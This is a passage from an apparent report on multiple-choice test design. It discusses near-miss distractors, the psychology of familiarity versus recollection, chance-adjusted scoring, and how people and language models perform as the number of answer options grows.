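Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, measured how much length matters by padding options with details that didn't help to answer the question. When the key was Paris, for example, they added a remark about the city's art, fashion and food. They padded either the key or one distractor in MMLU questions:

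| Model | Original options | Longer key | One longer distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% |

The smallest model was the most affected, scoring 36% or 89% on the same questions depending on which option was longer. The effect also grew with the amount of padding. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 65.5% to 70.0% when the longer key had fewer than 10 tokens, and to 84.0% when it had more than 20. But when Zhao and colleagues lengthened all the distractors, the models tended to choose the key, which was now the shortest option. The models may therefore be drawn to an option that is either longer or shorter than the rest.

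These models are old, and none reasoned before answering, so the effect may be smaller in current models. Leaving out a word is also a much smaller change than adding a clause. Even so, a test writer should check whether models avoid options with a word left out when the test uses invented material.

### Repairs that add new flaws

The audit in *BenchMarker* suggests that it is risky to have a language model rewrite distractors to remove such clues. MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU, with the average score of ten models falling from 79% to 63%. But the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. These shares of flawed questions are estimates, because language models made the judgments and agree with people only moderately well.

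One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors, "does not change", is also correct. Models scored lower on this question because they split between the two. A near-miss option can cause the same problem if it is also correct.

Balepur and colleagues also gave three models a list of the writing errors in TruthfulQA questions and asked the models to fix them. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced new errors into more than half of the questions.

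A sensible correction can reintroduce an earlier clue. Suppose a reviewer of the crossed question above decides that X B D C E is too far from the key and replaces it with A B C D Y. All three distractors are now near misses, but each is one edit from the key and two from each of the other distractors, so the key is again the most typical option.

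## Does a closer wrong option demand more exact memory?

Even when the options contain no clues, a person who doesn't remember the answer exactly may still pick the correct option because it looks more familiar than the rest. For example, someone comparing two drawings of a penny can feel that one is right without being able to point to anything wrong with the other.

Psychologists call this graded sense of match "familiarity" and contrast it with "recollection", or retrieving the detail itself, such as the fact that Lincoln faces right. Yonelinas (2001) measured both using people's conscious awareness, intentional control and confidence, and the three sets of results agreed. Familiarity behaved like a signal that can have any strength, while recollection behaved like a threshold process, in which a person either retrieves the detail or doesn't.

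Research on recognition suggests that people can often use familiarity to tell the correct answer from a wrong option that closely resembles it. The case for near misses assumes that they can't, because exact retrieval requires recollecting every part of the answer, whereas choosing by familiarity is a form of approximate matching.

### Tulving's picture halves

The psychologist Endel Tulving published the best-known experiment on this in *Similarity relations in recognition* (1981). People studied halves of pictures of outdoor scenes, such as landscapes and buildings. They later saw two halves together and had to choose the one they had studied. Suppose the key was the left half of a harbour. The distractor could be one of three things:

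- the right half of the same harbour
- the unseen half of another picture they had studied, such as a farmyard
- half of a completely new picture

The other half of the harbour is a corresponding distractor, meaning it resembles the key beside it. The farmyard half is noncorresponding because it resembles something the person studied other than the key.

In *The dissociations of confidence from accuracy in forced-choice recognition judgments* (Hanczakowski, Butowska and colleagues, 2021), people were least accurate with noncorresponding distractors. Their accuracy was 6 percentage points higher with corresponding distractors and 19 points higher with new pictures. Yet when they chose correctly, they were less confident against a corresponding distractor than against a noncorresponding one.

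A distractor that resembled the key was harder than an unrelated one, as test writers would expect, but surprisingly it was easier than one that resembled a different memory. Rollins, Khuu and Lodi (2019), in *Encoding variability accounts for false recognition of noncorresponding lures*, describe this order of difficulty as the general pattern in such tests. Heathcote, Bora and Freeman (2010), in *Recollection and confidence in two-alternative forced choice episodic recognition*, used faces to study the opposite effects on accuracy and confidence.

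Two halves of a harbour picture share a subject, a style and a moment of study, which is enough to change how people choose between them. They are not near misses in the strict sense, since they may have no object in common.

### Why similarity can help

People remember some pictures much better than others. Suppose a person paid close attention to the harbour and hardly looked at the farmyard, and that the four halves now feel familiar to these degrees:

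| | Studied half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Farmyard | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If each studied half appears beside the other half of the same picture, the person gets both questions right by choosing the more familiar half (3.0 against 2.2 for the harbour, and 1.0 against 0.2 for the farmyard). If the distractors swap places, the harbour question becomes easier (3.0 against 0.2), but the person gets the farmyard question wrong (1.0 against 2.2), even though their memory is the same. With corresponding distractors, whatever makes a picture memorable strengthens both options and so cancels out.

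This can be put more generally. Assume that the match strengths of the key and the distractor both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that the key is stronger on average by some gap, and that the two strengths have a correlation of ρ. The difference between them then has a mean equal to the gap and a variance of σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ). A person who always picks the stronger option is right whenever the difference is positive, which has a probability of

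Φ(gap / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. As ρ approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero, so even a tiny gap is enough for an almost perfect score.

The table gives examples with σ = 1. The last column is for a person who sees one option at a time and accepts it if its strength is above a cut-off halfway between the two averages. Their chance of being right is Φ(gap / 2σ), which doesn't depend on the correlation because they never compare the two options.

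| Distractor | Gap | ρ | Options side by side | One option at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to anything remembered | 1.5 | 0 | 86% | 77% |
| Resembles another remembered item | 0.8 | 0 | 71% | 66% |
| Near miss of the key | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 66% |

The near miss is the easiest of the three wrong options to reject in a side-by-side choice, even though it is nearly twice as close to the correct answer as the unrelated distractor. When shown alone, it is as hard to reject as the distractor that resembles another item.

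These numbers are illustrations. Tulving's results were less extreme, in that his new pictures were easier to reject than the corresponding halves. With the gaps in the table, a near miss becomes easier than an unrelated distractor only when the correlation is above about 0.72. A correlation of 0.4 and a gap of 1.8 for the new pictures would give 77% for corresponding distractors, 71% for noncorresponding ones and 90% for new pictures. The differences between these figures are close to those Tulving found.

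### What a high score can still prove

The formula also implies that similarity between the options can raise the score only if the person has stored something about the detail that the writer changed. Otherwise the gap is zero and the score is 50%, however high the correlation. Someone who reliably chooses the right answer over near misses must therefore have some memory of the detail, as long as the options contain no clues and the person can't work out the answer.

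A faint memory of many details, each too weak to retrieve, can add up to a small but dependable difference in familiarity without amounting to an exact record. For a question with three near misses instead of one, the values in the table give a score of about 78% if all four options are equally correlated. A person who remembered 70% of the answers exactly and guessed the rest would get the same score, so a researcher couldn't use accuracy alone to tell this person from one who had never recollected anything.

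The earlier calculations for the five-step Zoom procedure assumed that people either know the order or don't. With one distractor of each kind, someone who knew all the steps therefore scored 50% if they didn't know the order and 100% if they did. Someone who finds the right order only slightly more familiar than the wrong one can score almost anything in between.

Memory researchers disagree about whether familiarity and recollection are separate processes. Some think a single signal of varying strength explains recognition, and Heathcote and colleagues extended both single-signal and two-process models to account for their results with faces. The calculation above works on either view because it needs only a strength for each option. But if there is only one signal, a test can't separate people who recollect from people who don't, and "exact memory" just means a strong enough match.

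### Fast answers and unsure ones

A person could also reject a near miss by comparing the two options part by part to find where they differ, then trying to recollect that part. If this explained the advantage of corresponding distractors, the advantage should be greatest when people take their time.

*Response time and encoding strength* (Moreland and Clark, 2026) found the opposite when it examined how quickly people answered. The advantage over noncorresponding distractors was largest among the fastest answers, and it shrank or reversed among slower ones. Moreland and Clark conclude that similarity gives people more efficient access to memory rather than making them think harder. This fits an explanation based on familiarity, which researchers usually take to be faster than recollection. It isn't proof, because people choose how long to take, and the questions they answer slowly may be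 the ones they remember least well.

They also found a larger advantage for items that people had studied three times than for items studied once. The formula predicts this too, at least until scores get close to 100%. With a gap of 0.4, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 improves accuracy from 61% to 74%, a gain of 13 points. With a gap of 0.8, the same increase in correlation improves accuracy by 18 points.

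Zawadzka, Higham and Hanczakowski (2017), in *Confidence in Forced-Choice Recognition*, attribute a similar explanation for the low confidence to Clark. If confidence depends on how much stronger the chosen option is, the correct option should often be slightly stronger than a near miss but rarely much stronger. In the example above, the correct option is stronger by more than 2 in about 3% of the near-miss pairs, but in 20% of the pairs where the distractor resembles another remembered item. People would then choose correctly more often with near misses, even though they would less often feel sure of their choice.

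Another of Tulving's results doesn't fit this account. When people chose correctly, they were about as confident when the wrong option was a noncorresponding distractor as when it was a new picture, although the new picture was much easier to reject. Hanczakowski and colleagues concluded from four experiments that people base their confidence on the strength of the option they chose and largely ignore the one they rejected.

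Zawadzka and colleagues had already found evidence for this using words that differed from the studied ones by one letter. In their first experiment, 52 students saw 140 nouns for 0.7 seconds each, some once and some three times. A student who had studied "frog" and "tables" might then have to choose between "frog" and "table". Across the study, people were more confident when the word they rejected was also strong in memory. If they had been comparing the two words, a strong alternative should have made them less confident. One explanation is that a word chosen over a strong alternative is usually strong in memory too.

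Whichever account is right, confidence predicts accuracy as poorly here as it did with the Apple logo. People can be unsure of correct answers to near-miss questions and confident in their answers to questions they find harder.

### Patient Y.R.

Better evidence that familiarity can be enough comes from a patient known as Y.R. Damage to her hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, had disrupted her recollection but not her sense of familiarity. Holdstock and colleagues (2002) tested her memory for pictures of objects, using distractors that closely resembled the ones she had studied. She did worse than healthy people when she saw one object at a time and had to say whether she had studied it, but about as well as they did when each studied object appeared with its distractor.

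The usual explanation comes from a neural-network model called Complementary Learning Systems. In this model, similar objects have overlapping representations outside the hippocampus, so a studied umbrella and a near copy both seem familiar. The studied one still matches memory slightly better, which helps when a person sees both umbrellas. The difference is hard to use when the person sees only one, because they don't know how familiar the other would have been.

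One patient is weak evidence, and at least two later studies of other people with hippocampal damage found no such benefit from paired options. In *The contribution of familiarity to recognition memory is a function of test format*, Migo, Montaldi and colleagues (2009) therefore tested the explanation on healthy people. They found that familiarity was enough to choose between an object and its corresponding distractor. People relied more on recollection when they answered yes/no questions or chose between an object and a distractor that resembled a different studied object.

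In a yes/no test, recollection often works through "recall-to-reject". For example, a person sees a striped umbrella, recalls that the one they studied was plain, and says no. Such recall is much closer to what a test of exact memory is meant to require.

In *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes*, Trelle, Henson and colleagues (2017) compared the two formats in 32 younger and 32 older adults. In each of two rounds, people studied 200 pictures of everyday objects for three seconds each. Half of the test then showed pairs of similar objects, and half showed single objects. People also reported whether they remembered specific details or were going by familiarity.

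Both age groups did better with pairs, even after Trelle and colleagues converted the scores to a common scale. Correct answers relied more on familiarity in the paired format and more on recollection in the yes/no format. Overall, though, people attributed more of their correct answers to remembering details than to familiarity. The paired format makes recollection less necessary, but people can still use it.

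The reports weren't fully reliable either. People sometimes said they remembered specific details of an object they had never seen, far more often in the yes/no format. Test-takers who say they remember a detail may be responding to a wrong option that closely resembles what they saw.

The older adults did worse in both formats, which suggests that they had stored less detail, not just that they had trouble retrieving it. In a second experiment, which varied how many objects people studied, the older adults matched the younger ones on pairs but still did worse on single objects. Paired near misses therefore seem to be a good measure of whether the detail is in memory, but a poorer measure of whether a person can retrieve it when needed, as a nurse must when writing down a dose.

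### Choosing a format

Whether to show near misses beside the key depends on what the test writer wants to find out. Pairing the key with its own near misses is best for detecting a faint memory of a detail, because differences in how well people know each topic mostly cancel out. To find out whether people can retrieve the detail, the writer should keep them from comparing the options.

A test can use noncorresponding distractors, which are near misses of something other than the correct answer. For example, a question could ask which phrase appears in the preamble to the US Constitution, "promote the general Welfare" or "insure domestic Justice". The wrong option is a near miss of a different phrase in the preamble, "insure domestic Tranquility". It shares almost nothing with the correct answer, so test-takers can't find the answer by looking for the most typical option. A person who recollects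 "domestic Tranquility" will reject the wrong option at once. A person relying on familiarity has to compare two phrases that they may know equally well or very unevenly.

Some of the extra difficulty in this format is noise. In the earlier table, the score fell from 90% to 71% although the average gap was the same. A low score may mean that a person learned some phrases better than others, not that they remember fewer details. The format also requires a set of things the test-taker is supposed to know, so it doesn't suit a single question about an isolated fact.

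The other way is to show one version at a time and ask whether it is exactly right. People differ in how readily they say yes. With the near-miss values above, someone who sets the cut-off 0.5 below the distractors' average accepts 90% of the keys but also 69% of the near misses. The test writer must therefore include altered versions and count how often people accept them as well as the keys. A none-of-these option can require a similar judgment in a multiple-choice question, since the best-looking option may not be good enough.

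Comparing scores across formats is more informative than using any one format. A person with an exact record of everything should do well in all of them, while one who relies on familiarity should do much better with paired near misses than with single ones, beyond the advantage of having two options to compare. Each person should see a given item in only one format, because the first question exposes them to the key. Trelle and colleagues gave each person different objects in the two formats and rotated the objects between people.

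### Do the results apply to language models?

All of these experiments tested people, and it is an open question how far the results apply to language models. But the formula applies to any system that gives each option a strength and picks the strongest, provided the strengths are roughly normally distributed.

A language model can work this way if a researcher has it compute the probability of each version of a sentence separately. A near miss shares most of its words with the exact sentence, so anything that makes the subject or style more probable should raise both scores, and they are likely to be highly correlated. Suppose the model gives the exact sentence a probability of one in a million and a near miss one in ten million. It favours the exact sentence by ten to one, but would almost never produce it when generating text freely. Like Y.R., it could choose the right version without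 being able to supply it.

An ordinary multiple-choice question is harder to analyse. Because the model processes all the options together, it may not contain separate strengths that correspond to the ones in the formula. Researchers also have no agreed equivalent of recollection in a model. A model that writes out the sentence correctly before it is given the options has clearly retrieved it, but one that gives only the right letter may not have. Response times can't distinguish these cases as they might for people, because a model that answers with a single token does about the same amount of computation for every question of the same length.

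Researchers can still compare formats by giving a model each key with its own near miss, with a near miss of something else, and alone, and then having it complete the text with no options. If the model does well only when the key and its near miss appear together, its score on an ordinary near-miss test is poor evidence of exact retrieval. This comparison is easier with a model than with a person, because researchers can start a new conversation for each version so that the model won't remember having seen the key.

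## How many options should there be, and what does leaving the four-option format cost?

Most testing programmes use four or five options per question, largely by convention. A near-miss test could use many more, because even a five-step procedure has about 30 near misses. A longer list makes a lucky guess less likely, but it takes longer to read and may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

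### How guessing affects a score

With N options, the chance level is 1/N, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten, so the same raw score means different things on the two tests.

Suppose someone knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Their accuracy will be about k + (1 − k)/N. Rearranging this gives the chance-adjusted score, which is an estimate of k:

k = (accuracy − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

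Someone who knows half the answers should score 62.5% with four options and 55% with ten, and both scores adjust to 0.5.

The formula assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, which is often untrue when the options are near misses. Suppose a question has three distractors: one transposition, one omission and one substitution. Someone who knows every step but none of the orders scores 50%, which adjusts to 0.33, although they don't know a single procedure exactly. With three distractors of each kind, making ten options, the same person scores 25%, which adjusts to 0.17, so the longer list reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

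### Longer lists or more questions?

Lucky guesses also make a result less precise. Precision is usually measured by the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For someone who knows half the answers to four-option questions, the standard error of their accuracy on 100 questions is √(0.625 × 0.375 / 100), or 0.048. The adjustment divides this by 0.75, so the standard error of their estimated knowledge is 0.065.

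The table repeats this calculation for other formats. In the middle column, every test has 100 questions. In the last column, every test has 400 options in total, so tests with more options per question have fewer questions.

| Options per question | Standard error, 100 questions | Standard error, 400 options in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.061 (200 questions) |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.061 (133 questions) |
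| 4 | 0.065 | 0.065 (100 questions) |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.068 (80 questions) |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.087 (40 questions) |

Ten options give a more precise score than four if the number of questions is fixed. It takes about 136 four-option questions to match 100 ten-option ones. Adding more than ten options gains little, since the standard error would still be 0.050 if nobody could guess. But if the amount of reading is fixed, ten options are much worse than four, because the test has room for only 40 questions.

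The best number of options also depends on how much people know. With a fixed amount of reading, the standard error is smallest at about 1 + 1/√k options, where k is the proportion of answers a person knows. That makes three options best for someone who knows a quarter of the answers, four for someone who knows a ninth, and ten only for someone who knows one in 81. A hard near-miss test may therefore justify four or five options where an ordinary test needs three, but it is unlikely to justify ten.

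These figures leave out the time it takes to read the question. If reading the question takes as long as reading two options, three and four options are equally good for someone who knows half the answers. Near-miss questions are usually short and their options long, so the options take up most of the reading. But people who notice that the options differ in only two places may skip the rest of each option.

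Language models need little compute to read extra options, but good questions are scarce because someone has to check every answer key. This favours longer lists of options, as long as models handle them as well as short ones.

### Why three options are often enough for people

Michael Rodriguez recommended three options in *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (2005), a meta-analysis of 80 years of research. According to Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018), he concluded that more options do little to improve a test and typically lead to implausible distractors. Writing two good distractors also takes less time than writing three or four, and students can answer more three-option questions in the same time.

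Rodriguez found that going from four options to three raised the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points on average. Guessing alone would produce a similar increase for people who know half the answers and guess the rest, since their expected score rises from 62.5% to 66.7%.

The shortage of good distractors is central to his argument. Haladyna and Downing (1988), in *Functional Distractors*, describe a useful distractor as one that is plausible and that people who choose it tend to do worse on the test as a whole. Their later study, *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?*, examined three testing programmes and found that questions seldom had more than three useful options, meaning the key and two distractors. A typical four-option question therefore has one distractor that adds little.

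*More Evidence in Favor of Three-Option Multiple-Choice Tests* (1993) suggests that the extra distractor can do harm. Psychology students took four-option tests in one semester, and the next semester's students took the same 144 questions with three options. The three-option group did better even after a correction for guessing, which should have removed the difference if students either knew an answer or guessed. The fourth option may have misled students who partly knew the answer, but the three-option group may also have been stronger.

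Zoanetti, Beaves and colleagues, in *Fixed or mixed*, give a reason not to drop the fourth option everywhere. They used 60 questions to test doctors' and midwives' knowledge of monitoring babies' heart rates during labour. They gave 763 people a four-option version and 646 people a version without the weakest distractor. The shorter version was 5.7 points easier. Its reliability, a measure of how consistently a test ranks people, was 0.775, compared with 0.791 for the four-option version, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

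Zoanetti and colleagues estimated that six more three-option questions would close this gap. That would make 66 questions with 198 options, still fewer than the 240 in the four-option version. But they also cite research showing that answering time isn't proportional to the number of options, so the saving may be smaller than it looks.

Results for individual questions varied widely around the averages. Removing the weakest distractor made one question 27 points easier and another 15 points harder. On average, 1.18 of the three distractors in a four-option question didn't function, either because fewer than 5% of people chose them or because stronger test-takers favoured them. The researchers preferred a test that mixed three- and four-option questions, using whichever version of each question had worked better.

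### Can near misses fill a longer list?

The limit that Haladyna and Downing found doesn't seem to apply to near misses, because a writer can make them by rule instead of thinking of another believable mistake. Swapping two steps in a five-step procedure can produce ten different sequences, enough to fill a ten-option list.

A distractor is still useful only if some people choose it, and that depends on what they know. Someone who has forgotten the order of the steps may find all nine transposed options plausible. But anyone who knows which steps belong will rule out all nine substituted options, however carefully the writer chose the replacements. As with any distractor, the test writer has to count how many people choose each one to find out whether it works.

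A longer list of near misses can also make the key stand out more clearly as the most typical option. Including every combination of the changes avoids this clue, but the list doubles with each new change, from four options to eight to sixteen. As with the Apple logos, only three of the seven distractors in such a list with eight options are near misses. There are enough believable options, but most of the extra ones are further from the key.

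These extra options don't help much against partial knowledge either. Someone who is sure of every detail but one can narrow a crossed list of four or eight options to two, and then has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. To make guessing harder for them, the writer needs to include several versions of the detail they have forgotten.

### Do language models do worse with more options?

MMLU-Pro, the best-known example of a move to longer lists, raised the number of options in MMLU from four to ten. Models' accuracy fell by 16% to 33%, but the questions also got harder, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the extra options. To measure their effect, researchers have to keep the questions the same and change only the number of options.

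Several studies that varied the number of options found small effects. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, cite earlier work that found no significant difference between two, three and four options. They compared five options with eleven on 300 arithmetic problems. GPT-4o and two Llama models did about equally well with both, but Gemma 7B scored 12 to 22 points lower with eleven in the two conditions where the correct answer was usually or always one of the listed numbers. Extra options should not affect a model that works out the answer before looking for it in the list. On logic puzzles, however, all five models showed some significant differences, generally doing better with the shorter list.

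*SinhalaMMLU* (Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues, 2025) removed one randomly chosen distractor from five-option questions in Sri Lankan school exams. All six models, which date from 2024 or earlier, scored about 4 to 6 points higher. After adjustment for chance, the change ranges from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gained the most, and the weakest models gained no more than the better odds of guessing would explain.

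A much longer list doesn't necessarily cause errors if the answer is easy to look up. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that picks an option without writing any text first. The question asked for one user's access code, and the distractors were other codes from the same document. Jev made no errors with 2 to 64 options.

The model did much worse when it had to combine several records about one user from a log that also contained similar records about others. After sixteen changes to that user's projects, it gave the right final list 64% of the time. This rose to 99% when the researchers replaced the other users' records with essay text of the same length, which suggests that the similarity of the records caused the errors, rather than the length of the log. This matters for near-miss options because they are also very similar to one another.

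### One misspelling among 100 sentences

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) used a Korean spelling test with up to 100 options. The model saw a list of sentences and had to find the only one with an error, such as a wrong vowel or a missing space. For each of 30 misspelled sentences and each list length, Lee and Son drew 1,000 different sets of correct sentences and shuffled them.

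All the sentences came from a collection of 750, which the researchers had checked with three Korean spell checkers. They kept a sentence only if all three programs agreed on whether it was correct. In the easier condition, the distractors were short, simple sentences. The harder condition also included longer sentences with more complicated grammar.

With simple distractors, the two Gemini models and A.X 4.0, a Korean model, still scored 95% to 99% at 100 options. The harder condition separated the models much more:

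| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Chance-adjusted, 4 options | Chance-adjusted, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.75 | 0.13 |

An appendix to the paper gives 82.7% for Gemini 3 Pro at 100 options. Guessing explains very little of these drops. HyperCLOVA X Think did better than A.X 4.0 with four options but far worse with 100, so the four-option test would have ranked them in the wrong order for anyone who needs to search long lists.

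HyperCLOVA and EXAONE also showed strong position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it is. They picked one of the first ten sentences 53 and 31 percentage points more often, respectively, than the position of the error could explain, compared with less than 3 points for each of the other three models. The 100-option test therefore partly measured how HyperCLOVA and EXAONE behave when they can't find the answer.

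A list of 100 sentences is also a long text, and length alone can cause problems. To check this, Lee and Son added irrelevant material, such as an encyclopedia passage about astronomy or rows of symbols, before or after the question. At 100 options, the scores of the Gemini models and A.X varied by less than 14 points across these versions. HyperCLOVA was affected more, and in the easier condition, English text lowered its score by up to 48 points.

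The exact percentages depend heavily on the 30 misspelled sentences. The 1,000 trials per sentence give a precise average for those sentences, but how the models would do on other misspellings is much less certain. For Gemini 3 Pro, the 95% interval for the chance-adjusted score runs from 0.77 to 0.94.

The test also differs from a near-miss question because its distractors are unrelated sentences. A model can judge each one separately, so the task is closer to making 100 yes/no judgments than to comparing 100 versions of one sentence. If anything, the key is the near miss, because it differs from a correctly spelled sentence by one small change.

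### From 5 options to 640

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found similar drops in accuracy on other tasks, including diagnosing patients from hospital records and choosing the passage that helps to answer a question. On 1,000 passage-selection questions, going from 5 options to 160 lowered Qwen3 30B's accuracy from 99.3% to 91.2%, Llama 3.1 8B's from 95.3% to 62.2% and Phi-4-mini's from 88.0% to 28.7%. Step-by-step reasoning raised some scores, but accuracy still fell as the number of options grew.

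GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, scored 98.5% on the diagnosis task with 5 options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. The three smaller models scored between 0% and 9% with 640 options. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro were both close to perfect on short lists but clearly not on long ones. Newer models have since replaced them and may do better on long lists.

Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of length by adding irrelevant text to questions without adding options. On the passage task, up to 7,520 extra tokens made almost no difference or helped. On the diagnosis task, Llama lost up to 8.5 points. This is good evidence that length is not the main cause, but it isn't conclusive, because the padding never reached the length of the prompts with 160 options, which were about 14,400 and 18,600 tokens long on the two tasks.

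They offer two other explanations. One is that the model's score for the correct option falls as the list grows, while the score of the strongest distractor changes much less. Some of this is arithmetic, because the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. The other explanation is position bias. With 160 diagnoses, between 46% and 81% of the three smaller models' choices came from the first fifth of the list. Numbering the options in reverse made little difference, so low numbers alone don't explain the bias.

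Lin and colleagues tried two remedies, which Llama 3.1 8B's results on 160-option passage questions illustrate:

| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Show the whole list once | 57.5% | 1 |
| Shuffle the list several times, then choose among the winners | 76.5% | 5.8 |
| Split the list into groups, then let the winners compete | 71.0% | 42 |

The gain from shuffling is uncertain. When the researchers repeated that method with five different sets of shuffles, accuracy averaged 54.4%, lower than the accuracy from showing the list once. Splitting the list has a different weakness, since a key that isn't chosen in an early group can't be chosen later.

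Both remedies replace one question with several. Shuffling shows the full list every time until the final choice, while splitting uses only short lists. Both methods make sense for someone who has 160 possible diagnoses and needs the right one. A test writer decides how many options there are, and so could write shorter lists instead.

### A rule for how fast accuracy falls

*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) looked for a formula that predicts accuracy from the number of options. It gave Laya, a small model that sorts messages into categories, between 2 and 35 categories to choose from. Each longer list contained all the categories from the shorter ones, so the questions stayed the same.

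They worked with the odds of a correct answer, meaning correct answers divided by wrong ones. An accuracy of 95%, for example, is odds of 19 to 1. Their formula is:

ln(odds) = a − c × ln(N − 1)

The value of a depends on how well the model does with two options, and c measures how quickly extra distractors lower the odds of a correct answer. It would be 0 if extra distractors made no difference, and 1 if every distractor competed equally with the key, in which case doubling the number of distractors would halve the odds. For Laya, c was between 0.68 and 0.88, presumably because most of the extra categories were weak distractors.

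With a c of 0.75, a model that scores 95% with two options should score about 89% with four, 79% with ten and 38% with 100.

Khan and colleagues fitted the formula to lists of up to six options, and it predicted accuracy with 7 to 12 options to within 0.6 points on average. On a set of 24 categories, its average error for longer lists was 1.2 points. But it failed on a mixed set of 35 categories from five tasks, where its errors were 5 to 11 points for lists of more than 12 options. All of these results come from one small model and messages that another model wrote and labelled.

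Even so, the results from the larger models fit the formula surprisingly well. Calculating c from the shortest and longest lists gives 0.68 to 0.79 for the three models on Lin and colleagues' passage task, and 0.75 and 0.76 for the two Gemini models on the harder Korean test. For GPT-5.4, the scores at 5 and 160 options give a c of 0.80. With that value, the formula predicts 66% at 320 options and 53% at 640, close to the actual 68% and 49%.

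HyperCLOVA and EXAONE, the models that favoured early sentences, fell faster, with values of 1.10 and 0.94. A.X fell more slowly, at 0.52. A value well above the usual range may therefore be a sign that a model has stopped comparing the options properly.

Khan and colleagues also asked Laya to choose between the key and each distractor in turn. The share of lists in which Laya chose the key in every pairing was within 4.7 points of Laya's accuracy on the full list of 12 or 24 options. So most of the fall in accuracy came from adding competitors, any one of which Laya might choose over the key. The strength of the strongest competitor also predicted errors better than the number of competitors that beat the key. This suggests that adding one well-chosen near miss to a test question may cause more errors than adding several options that nobody would confuse with the key.

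### Can a longer list reveal faint memory?

A falling score can be useful, because exact and faint memory should respond differently to longer lists. The previous section compared a person who remembers 70% of the answers exactly and guesses the rest with one who only finds each right answer somewhat more familiar than its near misses. Both score about 78% with four options, so that score can't tell them apart. With other numbers of options, the same calculation gives different results:

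| Options | Exact memory of 70% | Chance-adjusted | Faint memory of everything | Chance-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 0.70 | 90% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 78% | 0.70 | 78% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.70 | 61% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.70 | 26% | 0.25 |

As options are added, a person with exact memory loses only lucky guesses, while a person with faint memory does steadily worse because each new near miss might feel more familiar than the key. The decline for the person with faint memory from 2 options to 100 corresponds to a c of about 0.70, close to that of most of the models above. Those models may therefore have been choosing the most familiar option at every list length, with no extra failure on long lists. A test-taker who remembers 70% of the answers exactly would have a c of only about 0.1 between 4 options and 100.

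Comparing two list lengths is therefore more informative than using either alone. A researcher could give a model some questions with four options and others with ten, and see whether the chance-adjusted score stays the same. The added options need to be as close to the key as the original ones, or they won't draw choices away from it. They also must not make the key more typical, because that could raise the score of a model that has no memory of the answer.

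A model may also score lower on the longer list because it has memorised the answer perfectly but fails to distinguish small differences among ten similar texts, or favours the first few. Testers can check for this by including the exact answer in the prompt and asking the model to find the matching option. This needs no memory from training, so any errors must come from handling the list. If the model makes no errors here but its adjusted score on the real test still falls with the longer list, faint memory becomes the more likely explanation.

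The same check would be worthwhile for people, who have to hold one long option in mind while reading the next. Three or four options are usually better for them, because the time they would spend reading extra options is better used for more questions. With four, a writer can also include every combination of two changes (neither, either one alone, or both).

For models, there is a good case for keeping four options in the main test and using ten only for a comparison. The main drawback of leaving the four-option format is that scores become harder to compare with those from existing tests. The chance adjustment doesn't solve this, since it corrects only for blind guessing. In the table above, the adjusted score of the person with faint memory falls from 0.70 with four options to 0.56 with ten, although their memory hasn't changed. Someone who replaced an ordinary four-option test with a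 ten-option near-miss test could easily mistake such a drop for evidence that the near misses had exposed a lack of exact memory.

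## What happens when the right answer, or the whole list of options, is taken away?

A test-taker can assume that one of the listed options is right and choose the best match, however long the list is. Researchers can remove that assumption by replacing the correct answer with an option such as "none of the other answers", which then becomes correct. They can also ask the question without any options.

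### Deleting the key

For the five-step Zoom procedure, a question might offer A C B D E, A B D E, A B C D X and "none of the other answers". Someone who knows the exact steps can reject the three near misses and choose the last option, while someone who picks the closest match will choose one of the near misses.

Removing the right answer is a weaker test of exact recall when the wrong options are ordinary distractors rather than near misses. A student who remembers only that Australia's capital isn't one of its biggest cities can rule out Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, and so correctly choose "none" without being able to name Canberra.

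When the wrong options are near misses, replacing the key with "none" can separate the two people compared earlier. One remembers 70% of the answers exactly, the other remembers all of them only faintly, and both score about 78% on an ordinary four-option test. With "none" in place of the key, the first person still scores about 78%, because 70% of the time they know the answer is missing, and they guess correctly in a quarter of the other cases. The second person has to decide whether even the most familiar option is familiar enough to be the key. With the same values as before and a cut-off halfway between the average near miss and the average key, they correctly choose "none" only about 51% of the time.

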